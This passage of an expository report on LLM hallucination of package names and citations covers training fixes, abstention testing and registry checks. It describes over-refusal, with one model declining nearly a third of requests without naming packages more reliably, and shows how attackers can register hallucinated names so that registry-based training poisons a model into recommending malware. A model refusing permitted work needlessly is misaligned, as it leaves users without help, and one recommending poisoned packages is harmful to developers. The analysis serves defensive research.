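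The test was also narrow. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts, which they chose because they produced many false names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same 20. The result shows that the effect persists when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks. The training also changed the 7B model's responses to ordinary instructions, about 70% as much as it changed the model's package recommendations by the researchers' own measure of drift.

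In one example, a model asked for a web framework at first named `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the researchers class as false. During training it came to name `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` instead. But `wsgiref` already comes with Python, so a user has no reason to install it. The registry lookup checks only whether a name exists, so training on its result can reinforce a real name that is wrong for the task.

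Training a model to avoid a false name can also make real names that share its tokens less likely, as Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier toy registry, the false `tide-reader` has a probability of 0.30 and the real `tide-parser` has 0.20. If training halves the probability of "tide", `tide-reader` falls to 0.15 and `tide-parser` falls to 0.10. If training instead halves the probability of "reader" after "tide", `tide-reader` still falls to 0.15, but `tide-parser` rises to 0.35. More than half of the false names that all five of Churilov's models share are one edit from a registered package, so the side effect could be worst when training suppresses the names that recur most.

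### When an attacker registers the name first

Slopsquatting can corrupt the labels that adaptive unlearning takes from the registry. If an attacker has uploaded malware as `tide-reader`, the lookup finds the package and marks the name as real. Training then reinforces the name's tokens instead of suppressing them, so the model learns to recommend the malware more often, and nothing in the training process would reveal the problem. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source of the labels.

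At the registration rate that Churilov measured, about 1% of the labels for false names would change in six months. Wrong labels on a random 1% of these names would do little damage, but an attacker can choose to register the names that models repeat most. Malware that a registry has since removed can cause the same error, because a copy of the registry saved while the malware was online would list its name as real.

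Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a saved copy of the registry, audited for such packages. A developer could also ignore packages registered after the model wrote the name, as Churilov did. Attackers can study a model's predecessors too, so a cautious developer would use a copy from before those models came out. But the training would then treat every legitimate package registered since as fabricated and teach the model to avoid it.

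### Matching the training to the cause

| What the evidence suggests | What training should do | Has anyone tried it on identifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| The same false name can return in every run | Label names by looking them up, not by comparing samples | Yes, on Python packages |
| Particular words in a request can trigger a name | Train on many rewordings of the request | Yes, on Python packages |
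| A new false name can replace a suppressed one | Sample again after each round and label whatever appears | Yes, on Python packages, but not on people's names |
| A limited memory accepts some false names | Put more weight on rejecting false names, at the cost of some real ones | Only for recognising strings, not for writing them |
| A familiar name in the question can suppress refusal | Pair questions the model can and cannot answer about the same name | Not in any of the studies described here |
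| The model may know part of a reference | Score each part separately | Not in any of the studies described here |

Comparing samples needs no answer key, but it fails to catch the most persistent errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a third of the errors therefore remained in the first three models and two-thirds in Claude, presumably mostly because the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

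Training a model to treat consistent answers as a sign of certainty could make such errors worse. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of their method in which they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". A question that produced `tide-reader` all ten times would go into the "sure" half. The training signal for recurring names has to come from an external check, such as looking the name up in a registry or bibliographic database, or running the code.

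Adaptive unlearning checks package names against a registry but never rewards the model for leaving a name out. An obvious next experiment would combine the registry lookup with a three-way reward, giving 1 point for a suitable real package, 0 for saying that the model knows of none, and −3 for a false name. The package would have to be suitable as well as real, because otherwise the model could collect points by recommending `numpy` for every task.

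### Familiar names, missing facts

Training needs to tie abstention to the fact the user wants, not to the person or project in the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but named a paper he did not write. Training on the usual datasets may instead teach a model to abstain according to how famous the person is. Suppose 90% of the questions a model fails are about obscure people and 90% of those it can answer are about famous ones. The model can then match 90% of the training labels by abstaining on obscure people and answering about famous ones, without assessing whether it can supply the fact.

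A better dataset would contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about each person. For Karpathy, it might pair a question about where he has worked, which the model can answer, with a request for the title of one of his papers, if repeated attempts show that the model can't give one. A model that used only fame to decide whether to answer would then be right half the time. For packages, the dataset would pair a request for a well-known framework's main package, which the model names correctly, with a request for an add-on, which it invents.

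Steering can increase refusals without training, but it acts on familiarity and so has the same weakness. In Brzezinka's experiment, steering made Gemma 4 12B refuse every question about famous athletes. A developer who applied the same steering would lose the correct answers along with the false ones.

Weaker steering might do less harm, but it would not necessarily affect the right names. Without steering, the famous athletes that the model refused to discuss were mostly those whose names looked less familiar in its internal activity (AUC 0.955). Among obscure and fabricated athletes, the same signal hardly predicted refusal (AUC about 0.6). Something other than familiarity seems to decide those cases, where an investigator most needs to tell a real name from a false one.

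The signal may be more useful for triggering a search than a refusal, because a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary search instead of a withheld answer. Brzezinka tested a familiarity probe for deciding, before the model answers, whether it should. The probe was competitive with other methods used at that stage, but methods that examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average. For package names, a developer can look up the name after the model produces it.

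### Giving the parts and withholding the rest

A model often knows who wrote a paper and roughly what its title is, but not its DOI. If a grader scores the reference as a whole, the model has to choose between fabricating the DOI and leaving out the paper. Scoring each field separately lets it give the authors and title and leave the DOI blank. The table applies the penalty of 3 to hypothetical but plausible confidence levels.

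| Field | Chance of being right | Expected score if the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 95% | 0.8 |
| Year | 85% | 0.4 |
| Title | 80% | 0.2 |
| DOI | 5% | −2.8 |

The model scores −1.4 on average if it writes all four fields and 1.4 if it leaves out the DOI. The reference has at most a 5% chance of being entirely right, so if it were scored as a single unit, the model would do best to withhold all of it. The user would then lose an author and title that are probably good enough to find the paper.

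The grader would have to check every field of a reference against the same publication. Otherwise a model could earn points for the real details in a reference to a non-existent paper, like the one GPT-4.1 gave for RFM analysis.

Adaptive unlearning already does much of what this requires, because it assigns a separate loss to each group of tokens. Spracklen and colleagues suggest bibliographic databases as another source of labels. A developer could reinforce the author, year and title when they match a record, suppress a DOI that does not, and train the model to write "DOI not known" in its place. Part of a package name is not useful in the way a paper's title is, because a package can't be installed without its full name. When the model doesn't know the name, it can describe what the package should do and suggest search terms for the registry.

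## Checking that abstention holds for identifiers

After training a model to abstain, a developer needs to check whether it now leaves out false names in particular or just gives fewer names of every kind. The share of given names that are false falls only in the first case. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests with one package name each, and 50 of those names are false. If the trained model declines 300 requests at random, about 35 false names remain. The share of requests that end in a false name falls from 5% to about 3.5%, but about 5% of the 700 names given are still false.

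A fair test therefore reports both rates. It also includes requests that mention nonexistent names, to see whether the model challenges them, and matching requests that mention real but rare names. The rare names let the tester count wrongful refusals, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

### Fewer answers, but no better names

Churilov's data on five models show how much the two rates can differ. The study counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code, which includes an empty reply or the word "none". The number of names given and the last column are calculated from the published counts and rates.

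| Model | Refusals | Package names given | False share of names | Answers with a false name, all prompts | Same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 30,200 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 26,100 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 34,100 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 34,400 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 19,600 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

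GPT-5.4-mini ranks best when fabrication is measured per answer and worst when it is measured per name. If its refusals are left out, it falls to third per answer. Refusing more often did not make its names more reliable. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never refused, it gave 36% fewer real names but only 11% fewer false ones.

The refusals may also have changed which prompts the comparison covers. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest false share of the five models on the Stack Overflow questions, but the highest or tied for highest on the requests written by a language model. Judging by the published rates, about 80% of its package names came from the model-written requests, compared with roughly 70% for the other models. With the same mix as the others, its false share would be about 4.6%, slightly below Gemini's and DeepSeek's but still well above Haiku's. Churilov warns that the prompts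 it answered may not be a random subset. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so many of the refusals may have had nothing to do with doubt about a package.

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing the same model before and after training, and comparing the names the two versions give on prompts that both answered.

### Asking for things that do not exist

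Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models detect impossible programming requests. They wrote 270 such requests by hand. Some were for an algorithm that would break a mathematical limit, and others were for a package nobody has published, such as the Rust crate `serde_ultra`. They gave 17 open-weight models these requests and 91 solvable ones, each a small edit away from an impossible request. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

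The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Every model failed on the same eleven requests. The models did worst on made-up npm packages, accepting them 94% of the time. They accepted misspelled versions of real package names only 14% of the time, so they were much better at detecting a flaw in a name than at detecting that a well-formed name was missing from the registry.

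Larger models were far better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities but only slightly better at rejecting false packages.

| Model size (weights) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible false names and features | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

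The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the small and mid-sized models, but not the large ones, with compressed weights. But two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, with 21 and 117 billion weights, accepted plausible false names at almost the same rate (79% and 80%). DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 of the false npm packages and Rust crates. MiniMax-M3 was the exception and accepted half of them. It also reached its output limit before answering 28 of the 361 requests, including eight solvable ones.

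DeepSeek V3.2 also shows why a developer has to test with both planted names and ordinary requests. In Churilov's study, only 2.93% of the JavaScript package names it gave were false, but a model that rarely invents names can still accept nearly any name a user supplies.

The wording of a request also matters. The models produced baseless code for 64% of impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, and for 43% of those that began by saying the user was learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who trains and tests a model with polite questions from learners could overestimate how well it will behave inside a company's software.

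### Refusals need checking as well

An answer can express doubt and still contain a false name. In 19% of the failures Dasu and colleagues recorded, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that had counted as abstentions in PhantomBench, their test with invented terms and names, and found false claims about related subjects in 11. A grader should therefore extract and check the identifiers in every answer, including those that begin with an apology.

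Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 answers to solvable requests, which suggests that models could refuse far more often without becoming overcautious. But the solvable requests matched the impossible ones in wording, not in how rare their packages were. A typical edit replaced an invented package with a real one that does the same job, so a model that rejected every obscure package might still have passed the test.

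In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen compared invented terms and names with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in a large corpus, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare items and 0.322 with those for common items. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in research. Given this correlation, training a model to decline invented names may also make it decline rare real ones. Three of the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common ones.

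Some of those refusals are correct, because a model may have no information about a rare name. A refusal is wrongful if the model had the answer. The tester can check this by asking the question again in several ways and requiring an answer.

Size was not a dependable safeguard in PhantomBench either. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the smallest Qwen 3 model gave a false answer 33% of the time. The rate fell to 16% for the version with 14 billion weights, then rose to 43% with 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from 4% with 8 billion weights to 36% with 70 billion. A developer who trains a small model to abstain should repeat the test on a larger one before assuming that the result holds.

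### Why a general guessing rate is not enough

Published figures on how often current models guess come mostly from questions about general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, covers law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. It defines the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

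This measures the share of wrong answers among all the responses in which a model does not give the right answer. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A knowledgeable model can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If partial answers were rare, about 24% of Claude's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's.

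These rates may not apply to identifiers. A test question has a single fact as its answer, so the model either answers or abstains. When a user requests a program, the package name is a small part of a long answer, and the model may be able to write the rest. A model that doesn't know the name should abstain on that part alone, and tests of short questions don't measure whether it does.

Results also differ between kinds of identifier, as Claude Haiku 4.5's opposite rankings for packages and citations showed. They differ even among software names. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested accepted 94% of false npm names, 63% of false Python names and 33% of false Java names. Each category had only 6 to 20 requests, so these figures are rough, but the gap between npm and Java is large. A low guessing rate is a reason to try a model, but the developer still needs to test it on the kinds of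 identifier it will write.

### Moving the check outside the model

Software around the model can also check names, which does not depend on the model detecting gaps in its own knowledge. One method, retrieval, searches the registry for packages whose descriptions match the request and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared retrieval with several other defences on eight small models, using 1,000 requests in each of four programming languages. One of the other defences was self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own list of packages and tries again. The table gives the share of package names that were false, averaged across the eight models.

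| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Retrieval worked best overall but worsened the JavaScript results for seven of the eight models. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm search index or the way they used it. Even with retrieval, a model can still write a name that the search did not return.

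Most of the share of false names remained under greedy decoding, as expected if many false names are the model's most probable choice. For two of the eight models, the published greedy and default figures are identical in all four languages, which looks like a copying error. When those two models are excluded, greedy decoding lowers the average share from 30.7% to 25.3%, so the conclusion is the same. The number of false names fell more sharply than the share. In Python it dropped by more than half, mainly because the models listed 40% fewer packages. Counting only false names would therefore make greedy decoding look much more effective than it was.

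When the request itself contained a false package name, greedy decoding made little difference. Either retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest false share in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. For a small Gemma model writing Python, retrieval cut the false share from 77.2% to 11.4%, but in Ruby no defence brought any model below 55%.

### Allowing only names on a list

Restricting decoding to a list can bring the rate of unlisted names to zero. In PackMonitor, Liu and colleagues use a program that scans the model's output for the command `pip install`. At each step after that, the program gives any token that cannot lead to a name on the PyPI list a score of minus infinity, and so a probability of zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. The program prepares the list of 706,618 names in advance so that each check is fast.

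In five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, the rate of false names after `pip install` fell from 3–8% to zero. Generating an answer took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on a standard set of programming problems did not change, but those problems ask for functions rather than install commands, so the restriction would rarely have applied.

The restriction also changes which real names the model recommends. In the toy registry used earlier, `tide-parser`, `sea-reader` and `ocean-reader` exist and `tide-reader` does not. After the model writes "tide", the restriction blocks "reader" and leaves only "parser". The table compares this with checking each name after the model finishes it and starting again if the name is not in the registry.

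| Name | No check | Restricted decoding | Lookup and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tide-parser` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| `sea-reader` | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| `ocean-reader` | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| All false names | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

Without a check, `sea-reader` is the most probable real name. Restricted decoding makes `tide-parser` the most common instead, because it turns every attempt at `tide-reader` into `tide-parser`. Looking up the finished name, and retrying if it doesn't exist, keeps the real names in their original proportions. At temperature zero, however, the model will write `tide-reader` on every retry unless the software reports the failed lookup to it.

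Restricted decoding also makes it harder for the model to abstain. Once the model has begun an install command, it has to finish with some name on the list, even if no listed package does the job. Software that instead looks up the name after the model has written it can ask the model to say that it knows of no suitable package. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid package may still be incompatible with the user's code. Their program also doesn't cover other places where package names appear, such as the files where projects list their dependencies.

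### When a lookup fails

A lookup shows only whether a name exists at that moment, so it will pass a false name that someone has since registered. This happened to about 1% of the false names in Churilov's study. A lookup can also pass the name of a malicious package that npm has taken down, because npm may leave a placeholder under the same name. The models suggested 13 names that led to such placeholders. It is safer to also check the registration date and search a database of known malicious packages.

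A lookup can also reject a correct name. Python's `math` and `json` modules come with the language and do not appear on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting such modules as false would have raised the default rate of false Python names from 24.7% to 32.3%. Software that deleted every name missing from the registry would have damaged correct programs.

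The hardest case is a real identifier attached to the wrong thing. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The `pywfm` package on PyPI is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The working identifiers that Ansari found attached to the wrong papers are the same kind of error.

Checking that such an identifier exists does not catch the error. The software has to retrieve the record behind the identifier and compare it with what the model wrote. For a DOI, it should compare the record's title, authors and year with those in the reference. For a package, it should compare the registry's description with the task, which would have exposed `pywfm` because it is a machine-learning tool and the task was to read oscilloscope files.
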